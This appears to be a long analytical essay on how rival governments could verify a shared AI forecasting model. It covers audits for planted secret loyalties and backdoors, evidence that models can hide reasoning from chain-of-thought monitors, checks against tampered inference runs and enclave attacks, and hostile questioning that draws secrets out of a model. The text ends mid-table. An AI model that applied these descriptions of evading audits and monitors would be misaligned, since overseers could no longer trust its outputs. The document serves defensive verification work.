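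A fixed set of tests detected nothing when the auditors did not know which politician the model served, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the hidden behaviour. When they knew the politician, the most successful test on any model worked in 17 per cent of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though with more false alarms. Three per cent is still a far larger share than a few hundred documents in a trillion tokens.

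Inspectors should therefore decide early whom a model might serve. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a trigger could be almost anything, but only a limited number of parties have the motive and means to plant a loyalty. For A and B, these would be only the two governments, their close allies and the companies that supplied the software or the starting model. Testing for each loyalty takes much more work than trying out a suspected trigger, because inspectors have to look for favouritism across many subjects.

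### Swapping the countries' names

The most useful test for favouritism is to ask the same question twice with the countries reversed. Suppose the scenario is: "A patrol ship from country 1 has rammed one from country 2 near a disputed reef." Inspectors ask about country 1's response in two opposite ways, and get these invented forecasts:

| Question about the next 30 days | Country 1 is A | Country 1 is B |
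|---|---|---|
| Will country 1 fire on country 2's ships? | 10% | 16% |
| Will country 1 avoid firing on country 2's ships? | 88% | 84% |
| Average chance of firing, from both answers | 11% | 16% |

The second question implies a 12 per cent chance that A fires and a 16 per cent chance that B does, so both questions show B as more likely to fire. On average, the model's forecast is 5 points higher for B than for A, and the odds are about one and a half times as high. If the gap had reversed in the second row, the inspectors should have attributed it to the wording. Bladon and Bent used opposite questions for this reason, and kept only 31 of their 79 scenarios for their main results. They also varied which country they named first and which one was the aggressor.

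One scenario proves little, so inspectors need many. If the gap varies from one scenario to another with a standard deviation of 12 points, the number needed to detect an average gap of 5 points is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / 5² ≈ 45

Detecting a 5-point tilt from outcomes, by comparison, takes about 660 settled questions. Name-swapping needs far fewer because it compares the model's own forecasts with each other, so luck in how events turn out doesn't affect the result. Inspectors can also finish the test in an afternoon, without waiting for the questions to settle.

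A gap may reflect past behaviour rather than bias, since B's navy may have fired more often. Inspectors can reduce this problem by giving the model the same invented history for both countries and telling it to rely on that history. They can also add other countries as a comparison. Lamerton and Roger made this kind of comparison with politicians when they told auditors everything about the hidden loyalty. The tests set off the behaviour in 18 per cent of attempts for the right politician and in 4 to 8 per cent for four others.

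A and B should also swap the names in the real evidence file. If the model gives A's system a 2 per cent chance of escape, but 9 per cent when the file names B as the owner, A has to explain what about its ownership makes the system safer.

### Checking related forecasts

Name-swapping may miss a model that gives a false answer to only one or two questions. Checking whether related probabilities are consistent is better at catching this, because a single false answer has to fit with many honest ones to go unnoticed.

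Suppose the model puts the chance of an escape at 2 per cent. Inspectors then ask about the final safety tests. The model gives a 30 per cent chance that the tests reveal a serious flaw, a 25 per cent chance of escape if they do, and a 3 per cent chance if they do not. Together these answers imply

0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.096

or nearly 10 per cent, about five times the headline figure. To avoid this, A would have to alter the model's answers to every related question that B might think of.

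Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this rule and nine others. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For a forecast *p* that an event will happen and a forecast *q* that it will not, the measure is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If the two forecasts add up to 100 per cent, the result is zero. Forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent give about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 2 and 88 per cent also miss 100 by 10 points, but they give 0.045. The measure is therefore well suited to rare dangers, where a few points make a large difference.

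Models without hidden behaviour also break these rules, so inspectors should compare violations on sensitive questions with violations on routine ones. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some rules. But when the researchers adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became neither more accurate nor more consistent on other rules. B therefore has a reason to keep some of its checks secret until A has finalised the weights, since a model that A has prepared for the known checks may still fail the others. However, a model that underestimates every danger from A's systems to a similar degree could pass all the checks.

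### Comparing the answer with internal signals

Inspectors who have the model's weights can also examine what happens inside it before it answers. The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which Bladon and Bent read directly. A forecaster that answers "2 per cent" may have given "15 per cent" almost the same probability, which inspectors could not see from the answer alone.

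A more ambitious test uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing text. Engineers can train a small program called a probe to estimate the probability of an event from these numbers. A and B could train a probe on several thousand settled questions whose answers neither side had reason to falsify, then use it on the question about A's system. If the model's answer is 2 per cent and the probe's estimate is 15 per cent, inspectors should investigate, though the probe may be wrong.

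Lamerton and Roger cite research in which simple probes detected models with planted backdoors, but it is unclear whether such probes would work on a model trained to deceive. Interpretability tools, which translate a model's activations into understandable terms, had mixed results in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. One of the hidden behaviours was criticism of AI regulation, which the investigator identified through ordinary conversation in 1 of 16 runs on one model. A tool that labels recurring patterns in the activations raised this to 8 runs, but two tools that needed no access to the model's internals each raised it to 15. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, tools that used the model's internals made the investigator slightly less successful on average.

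*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that signs of a model's loyalty to someone may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about them. This is a particular problem with forecasting models, because a good one needs detailed knowledge of what A's government wants. Inspectors will find that knowledge whether or not the model favours A.

### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks

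A forecasting model's written reasoning may not be an accurate record of how it reached its number. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading this reasoning is a valuable way to catch misbehaviour, but they warned that the method is imperfect and may not remain available.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps, and recent ones are better at leaving out particular content when told to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026)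 concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent.

A forecaster could therefore arrive at 2 per cent for one reason and write down another. B can still check the past cases, evidence and arithmetic in the written argument. It can also test whether the argument affects the forecast, for example by changing the starting rate in the text from 2 to 10 per cent and letting the model continue. If the forecast hardly moves, something other than the written argument determines it.

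Ease of inspection is another reason to favour a small forecaster. OpenAI found that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing anything down, so a weaker model probably has to write down more of its reasoning, where inspectors can read it.

### What a clean audit is worth

When an audit finds a fault, B can prove it by giving A the question to run on its own copy of the weights, so that both see the same suspicious answer. Testing cannot similarly prove that a model has no faults, because inspectors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

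If B asks 10,000 randomly chosen questions and finds no tampered answers, B can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 questions of that kind get a tampered answer. But A would choose a trigger that no random test would contain.

The audit results from AuditBench give a rough idea of how much reassurance B should take. Suppose officials in B think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hidden behaviour. They run an audit that would find it 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The remaining chance is

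0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5 per cent

With an audit that succeeds only 22 per cent of the time, it is still 8 per cent. Repeating the same audit helps less than this calculation suggests, because a method that misses a behaviour once will often miss it again.

Audits also raise false alarms. When Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor was told exactly what to look for, it drew loyal-looking answers from the smallest Qwen model in 70 per cent of conversations, before anyone had trained that model to be loyal. Inspectors therefore need to run every test on a comparable clean model as well. They should also include a few models with planted faults, without telling the auditors which they are. If the auditors miss most of the planted faults, B has little reason to trust the audit.

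The two governments should keep searching for hidden behaviour after they start using the forecaster. If the weights are public, they should also pay outsiders who find faults. If someone discovers a trigger two years later, they can search the stored questions for it, rerun the affected forecasts without it, and see which decisions relied on a false number.

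## Running the forecasts on machines both sides trust

Even after a thorough audit of the model, B still has to confirm that the audited weights produced the forecast it receives. Suppose A runs the agreed model in its own data centre and announces a 2 per cent chance that its new system will escape. B knows the model well but did not observe the run.

### How a sound model can give a false forecast

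Customers who pay companies to run AI models have the same problem. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of companies that run Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. Some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to Moonshot's own in how they used software tools. In another case, a fault in Anthropic's service sometimes made the model answer English questions with Thai or Chinese characters, but it went unnoticed for weeks.

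A government could cause such changes on purpose and choose less obvious ones. Besides swapping the weights or adding instructions, an operator can store the weights with fewer digits (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025, *TOPLOC*).

A could also cheat without altering anything. Suppose the model's forecasts average 15 per cent and typically vary by 6 points from run to run. If A runs the question fifty times, the lowest forecast will be about 13 points below the average, so A can report 2 per cent and produce a genuine record of that run.

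The two governments therefore need to fix and log every part of a run:

| What to fix | How A could misuse it | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Load a copy with extra training | Hash of the files |
| Numerical precision | Round the weights until the forecast moves | Number format |
| Question and instructions | Add "treat official denials as reliable" | Full text the model received |
| Evidence | Leave out an awkward report | Hash of the frozen news collection, and every search result |
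| Sampling settings and random seed | Try different seeds until one gives a low answer | The settings, the seed and how the two sides drew it |
| Software | Change text on its way in or out | Hash of every program |
| Number of runs | Report only the most convenient one | Every answer, including those from failed runs |
| Answer | Edit the number afterwards | Full text, with its hash published at once |

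The sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The most important setting is the temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. A and B should sign everything except the seed before they draw the seed together, so that A cannot adjust the instructions to suit a particular seed.

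A could still write a false log. B can check it most directly by repeating the run and comparing the answers, but the answers often differ even when the log is accurate.

### Why repeated runs differ

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness from the choice of tokens, so the same question should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

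The cause was the number of other requests the server was handling. The server processes requests in batches, and the software splits long sums differently depending on the batch size. That changes the rounding, as in training. Usually the effect is too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the answers can differ from that point on.

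The difference was harmless in the case of Feynman's birthplace. But a forecaster that writes several pages of reasoning encounters many more such near-ties, and one of them might affect which past cases it compares with A's system.

The researchers fixed the problem by making the software split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent after engineers built the fix into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Their version also gives identical answers at higher temperatures if the seed is the same. At the time, it did not support models that use only part of their weights for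 each token, and it needed further changes to spread one model over more than two chips.

A and B can easily accept such a slowdown, since they will run a few hundred important questions rather than serve millions of customers. But the fix guarantees identical answers only on the same type of chip with the same software. If B uses chips from another maker, it needs either the slower fixed-order arithmetic that Arun and colleagues developed or a check that allows for small differences.

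### Checks that allow for rounding

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, uses the way software chooses a token at random. The model gives each possible next token a score, the software adds a random number generated from the seed, and the token with the highest total wins. Suppose A's machine calculates these totals (the figures are invented):

| Next word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
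|---|---|---|---|
| low | 3.10 | 0.40 | 3.50 |
| small | 2.90 | 0.59 | 3.49 |
| high | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

A's machine writes "low". B feeds A's text into its own copy of the model, with the same seed, and recalculates the totals. Because of rounding, B might get 3.495 for "low" and 3.496 for "small". B's machine would have written "small", but the gap is only 0.001, so "low" is a plausible honest result. If A's log contained "high" instead, the gap would be about 2.3, far more than rounding could explain.

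In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when both sides were honest. With about 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. B does less work than A because it can process the finished text all at once, while A's machine had to write it token by token.

The method was less sensitive when the two sides used different chips. For one Qwen model, normal differences between two types of Nvidia chip were large enough to hide a small change in temperature, though not a wrong seed or 4-bit weights. The method also usually averages the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens. That works for finding a faulty service, but A may want to change only one token, the number at the end of a long answer, so B should check the gap for that number separately.

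TOPLOC checks the model's internal calculations instead. Every 32 tokens, A's machine records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects the largest values least, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The fingerprints for a 2,000-token forecast take up about 16 kilobytes. B runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares its values with the fingerprints.

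On one of their measures, Ong and colleagues accepted an answer if at most 38 of the 128 numbers failed to match. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches, even across different chips and software. Adding hidden instructions, such as always praising tacos or avoiding the subject of poverty, produced at least 67 mismatches, and swapping in a different model produced at least 125. But they warn that small changes to the instructions or slight extra training would be much harder to detect, and those are the changes A would be most likely to make.

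TOPLOC also has a more basic gap. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, an operator can write any text, run it through the correct model and get a valid fingerprint. So A could type "2 per cent" by hand and pass the check. B would also need Token-DiFR to confirm that the model would have chosen those words.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model partly on strangers' computers. The checks ran up to 100 times faster than the original work, and the organisers could reduce the work further by checking only a random sample. Participants did not know which answers the organisers would check, and they lost their reward for a false one. Sampling suits A and B less well because a single false forecast about an escape could cause most of the harm, so they should check every forecast that either government plans to cite.

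### Comparing averages

If B can't match A's software or chips closely enough for these checks, both sides can run the question many times and compare averages. Suppose single forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points. The average of 100 independent runs then has a standard error of

6 / √100 = 0.6 points

A and B each have an error of 0.6, so the gap between their averages has an error of

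√(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85 points

A gap of 2 points is 2.4 times this error, so a larger gap would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If A's average is 9 per cent and B's is 15 per cent, the two sides almost certainly did not run the same thing.

The test also detects smaller changes reasonably well. If A has lowered its forecasts by 3 points, the gap will exceed the 2-point threshold about 88 per cent of the time. With 1,000 runs each, the threshold falls to about 0.6 points. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens, so 100 runs of 10,000 tokens each would cost a few dollars.

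If the two sides fix the number of runs in advance and publish the average of all 100, A also gains nothing by looking for a lucky low answer. They should estimate the spread from the runs, since forecasts that average 2 per cent will probably vary by much less than 6 points. For such rare events, a gap of 2 points would double the risk, so they should also compare odds.

### Running one's own copy

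All these checks require B to have the weights. Once B has them, it can run the model on its own machines and use that forecast. A cannot add instructions or remove a document on a computer in B's defence ministry, and B doesn't need to know anything about A's chips.

B could lie about its own result, but A has the same weights, question and evidence and can repeat the run. If the weights and evidence are public, a university in a third country can repeat it too. A government will have to explain any forecast it announces that nobody else can reproduce.

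B still has some reason to doubt its hardware if the chips come from A's country. To go unnoticed, a hidden flaw would have to be triggered by the forecaster and change its answer the same way on both governments' machines. B can guard against this by repeating the question on chips from another maker. For example, the Chinese government could compare average forecasts from Nvidia and Huawei chips, even if the two can't produce identical text.

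Sharing weights is easiest with a small forecaster trained on published data, because anyone who can afford the training can produce the weights anyway. Sharing them is much harder if the forecaster is built on A's most advanced model, because A could never take the weights back. If A keeps the weights, B has to trust a forecast from a machine it doesn't control.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show, without revealing the weights, that A ran the ones it committed to. But Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. The practical alternatives rely on hardware.

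### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep data secret and prove which program ran. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that modern versions are supposed to protect whole virtual machines or AI chips even when an attacker controls all the other software on the computer. For A and B it would work roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for it.
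2. A starts the forecaster in the enclave, and the chip calculates a hash of the program. The program in turn hashes the weights it loads.
3. B sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. This signed statement is the attestation. The random number stops A from sending an old one.
4. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the version its inspectors audited.

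The memory stays encrypted throughout, so B would learn the forecast and the hashes but not the weights. This solves the problem if everything works as intended.

But B has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who can issue certificates can issue one for a fake chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the leading processors with such features, are American companies. China's government would have to believe that none of them would ever help US intelligence, and the US government would have the same problem with a Chinese chip.

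The suspicion has precedents. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They add that commercial chip makers are usually in a hurry and don't design their products to withstand attacks by governments. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a chip almost invisibly by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves the visible layout unchanged.

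Enclaves are also vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. The TEE.fail equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Researchers used it to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with Intel and AMD processors. They also showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's protections and run AI work outside them.

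With a stolen key, A could run a different program and sign a statement that the approved forecaster had run, and the statement would pass B's check.

SecurityWeek notes that the TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the machine. That requirement reduces the risk for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but A has physical access because it owns the building. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem, according to SC Media. Scher and Thiergart had already warned in 2024 that the enclaves on existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state.

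Moving the machine to B's territory would only reverse the problem, because B could then try to extract A's weights. Enclaves are still a useful extra barrier against thieves and dishonest employees, but A and B shouldn't rely on them alone while one side has custody of the machine.

### The precedent of warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the early 1990s. A future treaty might require a country to dismantle warheads, and inspectors would want to confirm that the warheads are real. They could do this by measuring the radiation, but the measurements would also reveal secrets of the design. Engineers have therefore built information barriers, devices that measure the radiation and show only a pass or a fail.

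When inspectors measure a weapon, the host country has to be sure that the measuring device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that it has no hidden switch. A host that owns the weapon, controls the room and builds the device can rig it to always show a green light (Princeton Engineering, 2019). If the inspectors build it, the host will worry about what it records. The order of custody makes this worse. Kütt and Glaser (2017), in *Vintage Verification*, point out that the host has the device last before the measurement and the inspectors never get it back afterwards.

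Britain and Norway began developing such equipment together in 2007, in the first attempt to involve both a country with nuclear weapons and one without. One prototype confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, a stand-in for the material in a warhead. Another was designed to measure the ratio of two forms of plutonium. The partners used a simple modern chip and published the circuit plans and software. Yet in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system, mainly because neither side could fully trust the electronics.

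Kütt and Glaser built their information barrier from old electronics: an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s, with a 6502 processor designed in the 1970s. The processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped all of them. Its designers are very unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat this kind of warhead inspection, because nobody had proposed it yet. The device sorts radiation readings into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a trusted warhead, which takes two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser tested it on a mock warhead with ordinary radioactive sources.

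A language model is far too big to run on a 6502 processor. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion multiplications for each token. Even at 10,000 multiplications a second, a generous estimate, a 6502 would take about nine days per token, and the weights would not fit in its memory.

However, some jobs around the model are small enough for a very simple processor, such as comparing hashes, combining the two sides' random numbers into a seed and keeping a signed count of the runs. If A and B both trust that processor, A can no longer hide the 49 runs it didn't like. The two sides would still need another way to trust the large chips that do the forecasting.

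### A sealed room with randomly chosen machines

The data centre that Scher and Thiergart called a "tall order" had to be big enough to repeat parts of AI training, and all parties had to trust it not to leak. A forecaster needs much less space. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes and fits on one server, so A and B might need only a guarded room in a neutral country. Even A's largest models would probably need only a few racks.

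To trust the machines in it, they could choose them at random:

1. A and B buy 40 identical servers from ordinary stock and guard them together.
2. Officials draw lots. Twenty servers go to the two sides' laboratories, which take them apart, and twenty go into the room.
3. A loads its weights, and both sides confirm the hash against the audited version.
4. Several servers run the same question with a seed drawn on the spot, and the two sides compare the answers.
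5. Only the forecast leaves the room. Afterwards both sides watch the destruction of every part that held the weights.

This deals with the custody problem in warhead inspection, because inspectors can dismantle machines that have never held a secret. A can't know in advance which servers they will take. If someone has tampered with 5 of the 40, the chance that all 5 escape the draw is

(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) ≈ 2.4 per cent

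If only one server has been altered, inspection will miss it half the time, but the altered server's answers would then differ from those of the others. At an assumed price of $300,000 each, taking apart twenty servers would cost $6 million, which two governments can afford.

Random choice does not protect against a flaw in every chip of that type unless the laboratories recognise the flaw. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so finding a subtle change in one is far harder than checking a 6502. A and B could add servers with chips from a different maker and compare averages, but A would have to let its weights run on a rival's chips inside the room.

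The room also has to stop secrets from leaving. A forecast in whole percentage points has 101 possible values and so carries less than 7 bits of information, while the model's weights take up about 500 billion bits. B could not smuggle out a useful part of the weights through the forecasts, but it might get the answer to an important yes-or-no question. The builders would also have to block radio signals and filter the power supply, since both can carry information out.

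### Purpose-built chips

A more ambitious plan is to build hardware for parties that distrust each other. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data going in and out. The enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its signing key, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

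In a joint forecasting system, the guarantee processor could hash the weights, instructions and evidence as they enter and sign the forecast as it leaves. An enclave does nearly the same thing, but here the whole design would be public, and the memory would sit inside the enclosure, where an attacker could not easily place a device like the one used in TEE.fail. A could even put its model on such a machine in B's territory, so B could ask its own questions without being able to copy the weights.

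Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to help rivals trust the device. The rivals could design it together and make each engineer justify every choice, which would make it harder to insert a hidden weakness. If they can't work together, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. Each side could also build one of two nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie think such duplication might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

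Someone would also have to monitor the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing every guarantee processor, assigning finished devices to customers at random, and examining about one device in every 1,000 in detail. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch with 1,000 compromised devices, but they would almost always miss a single compromised device. A and B need only a few dozen devices, so they can dismantle half of them instead.

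Nobody has yet shown that such an enclosure can withstand a determined government. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chips with the features built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace ordinary ones in advanced AI development. Much of that time is spent waiting for older chips to become obsolete, which a single forecasting room wouldn't need to do. Changing the chip designs would take an estimated one to four years, and adding parts to existing chips could be quicker.

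If A and B need a forecast in the next year or two, they have a strong reason to choose a model whose weights they can share, even if A's secret model is more accurate.

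## Using secret information, and the incentive to misreport it

Even a forecaster that both governments trust can use only the information they let it access, and the best evidence about war plans or an unreleased AI system is secret. For example, the American and Russian experts who assessed Iran's missiles from open sources in 2009 had no reliable information on its solid-fuel motors.

Suppose again that the shared forecast of an escape, based on public evidence, is 15 per cent, while A's own model, which also uses A's secret test results, gives 4 per cent. If 4 per cent is right, the shared forecast's expected Brier penalty is 0.11², or about 0.012, higher than that of A's model. A and B lose roughly as much accuracy by choosing a model small enough to audit. Cryptographers and AI researchers have proposed three ways to use such secrets without showing them to the other side.

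### Calculating with numbers that stay secret

In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a result from their private data, and each learns only the result. The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used it to measure the gender pay gap, according to ACM Queue.

Suppose A's laboratories had 30 unreported AI accidents last year and B's had 50. The total would give a forecaster a better starting rate. The two governments can add the numbers as follows, keeping only the last two digits of every sum:

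1. A picks a random number, 82, and works out what to add to it to get 30. The answer is 48, since 82 + 48 = 130, which becomes 30. A keeps 82 and sends B the 48.
2. B splits its 50 into 17 and 33 in the same way, sends A the 17 and keeps the 33.
3. A adds 82 and 17 to get 99, and B adds 48 and 33 to get 81.
4. They exchange these sums and add them. The result is 180, which becomes 80.

B learns nothing from the 48, because A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99. But once B knows that the total is 80, it can subtract its own 50 to get A's secret. The method hides each side's secret during the calculation, but can't stop the other side from working it out from the answer. A and B would have to settle for learning less, such as only whether the total is above 75. Cryptographers can make that comparison on the split numbers without either side seeing the total.

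The closest existing thing to a joint forecast from secret data is a program that lets two satellite operators calculate the probability of a collision without showing each other their orbits. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) described the program, which took a few minutes to run on an ordinary laptop. Operators are still reluctant to share precise orbits, even though an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009.

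The method has since become faster. Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, in *The Final Security Frontier* (2026), ran a secure collision-avoidance calculation in 7.38 seconds on a small radiation-tolerant computer. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, added a missing step, a way to estimate a satellite's position between two recorded points while keeping the points secret.

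The 7.38 seconds is for parties who follow the agreed procedure, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A and B would also need protection against a participant who breaks the procedure, which increases the running time. For a different task, in which three satellites plan an inspection, Brandon and colleagues needed 0.28 seconds without that protection and 2.7 seconds with it.

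A language model does far more arithmetic than a collision formula. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token to run a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 2,000-token forecast would take about a week. That might be acceptable for one important question a year, but averaging 100 runs would take almost two years.

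A short formula is more practical. A and B could openly use a language model to help them write one with blanks for the secret numbers, then fill in the blanks using multiparty computation. This works for counts of accidents or missiles, but not for a 200-page test report.

### An AI that reads both sides' files

For documents, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trusted capable model environment". The parties agree on a model, its instructions, what each party may enter and which answers the model may give. The model reads everyone's files in a sealed environment, gives one of the permitted answers and keeps no memory of what it read.

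In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database but can answer only "YES" or "NO". A and B might allow eleven answers, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

Shumailov and colleagues list three requirements. The model must retain nothing between uses, the users must be able to verify the rules on what goes in and out, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough for the task. In January 2025 they considered all three only partly achievable. They acknowledged that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography because the guarantees depend on how a model behaves rather than on a mathematical proof.

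Duddu and He built a working version in 2026 with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, running in secure enclaves. In one test, a model held a private document and answered other people's questions about it. The enclave did not stop a model from repeating secrets, and without further protection, hostile questions drew out sensitive details in 59 to 100 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

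They added two defences. Extra training made the models resist hostile questions, and a second model checked each answer and rewrote any that revealed a secret. Leaks then fell to between 1 and 3 per cent. Requests to describe or spell out a secret still worked in 2 to 5 per cent of cases. An answer took about 11 seconds, or 40 if the second model rewrote it.

These figures are encouraging but probably understate the risk of leaks. The sensitive details were mostly names and similar items that software had marked in advance, whereas a military secret may be a pattern across many files. The model that checked the answers for leaks was the same type as the one that had filtered them, so it may have missed the same leaks. Repeated questioning also raises the risk. If each hostile question has a 2 per cent chance of causing a leak, 50 of them have about a 64 per cent chance of causing at least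 one.

The method also depends on hardware that a government may be able to defeat if it has physical access. A and B would do better to run such a model in the jointly guarded room and restrict its answers to a few numbers, such as "10 per cent", so that it cannot quote a test report.

### The confidential auditor

Forethought has sketched an AI auditor that would investigate government A's records on behalf of both A and a rival government, B. A and B would agree on its questions, such as whether A's safety tests found signs that the tested system tries to escape. The auditor would read A's data, ask for anything important that seemed to be missing, and write a report for both governments. The operators would then delete A's data from the auditor's servers.

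This is the most useful of the three approaches against a government that lies, because the auditor can compare records with one another. To go undetected, a doctored test report would have to match the computing logs, the engineers' messages and the dates of their software changes. But the auditor's written report can leak much more than a number can, and A would have to trust that nobody kept a copy of its data. Forethought considers the auditor technically difficult because its most useful versions may need to be very reliable.

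| | Multiparty computation | Trusted model environment | Confidential auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Formulas with a few secret numbers | Questions about secret documents | Investigating one side's records |
| What the other side sees | The result | One of the permitted answers | A report |
| Time today | Seconds or minutes for a formula, about a week for a small language model's forecast | 11 to 40 seconds an answer with small models | Still a sketch |
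| What keeps the data secret | Mathematics | Hardware, filters and the model's behaviour | The same, plus deletion |
| Can it notice a false input? | No | Only if the files contradict each other | Sometimes, by asking for more records |

### Why governments would lie to a machine that keeps secrets

Satellite operators have little reason to enter a false orbit, because they could lose their own satellite. Many of the facts are also easy to check. Brandon and colleagues point out that anyone with a good ground station can measure a satellite's position, so only details such as the precision of its sensors need to stay secret. Governments contributing to a forecast of war have more reason to misreport, and their information is harder to check.

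In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two states dispute $100. Fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

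Fearon argued that two rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win a war. They disagree because each knows things the other doesn't. Both could gain by sharing what they know, but each also wants a larger share of the $100. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

A rival learns nothing from a government's mere claim to be strong. If government A conceded more whenever government B claimed to be strong, B would make the claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn to ignore it. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

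Japan had both problems in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not persuade the Russians just by saying that its army was better than they thought, because they had no reason to believe it. It also could not explain its plan of attack without making the plan less likely to work.

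Japan could have entered its plan into a forecaster that keeps its inputs secret, without showing the plan to Russia. But Russian leaders would still have wondered whether the plan and the figures Japan entered were real.

The following example, with invented figures, shows what a lie could be worth. A and B dispute an oil field worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $20 billion. Each has 300 missiles, and they have agreed on a very simple forecasting formula:

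A's chance of winning = A's missiles / (A's missiles + B's missiles)

| | A enters 300 (true) | A enters 450 (false) |
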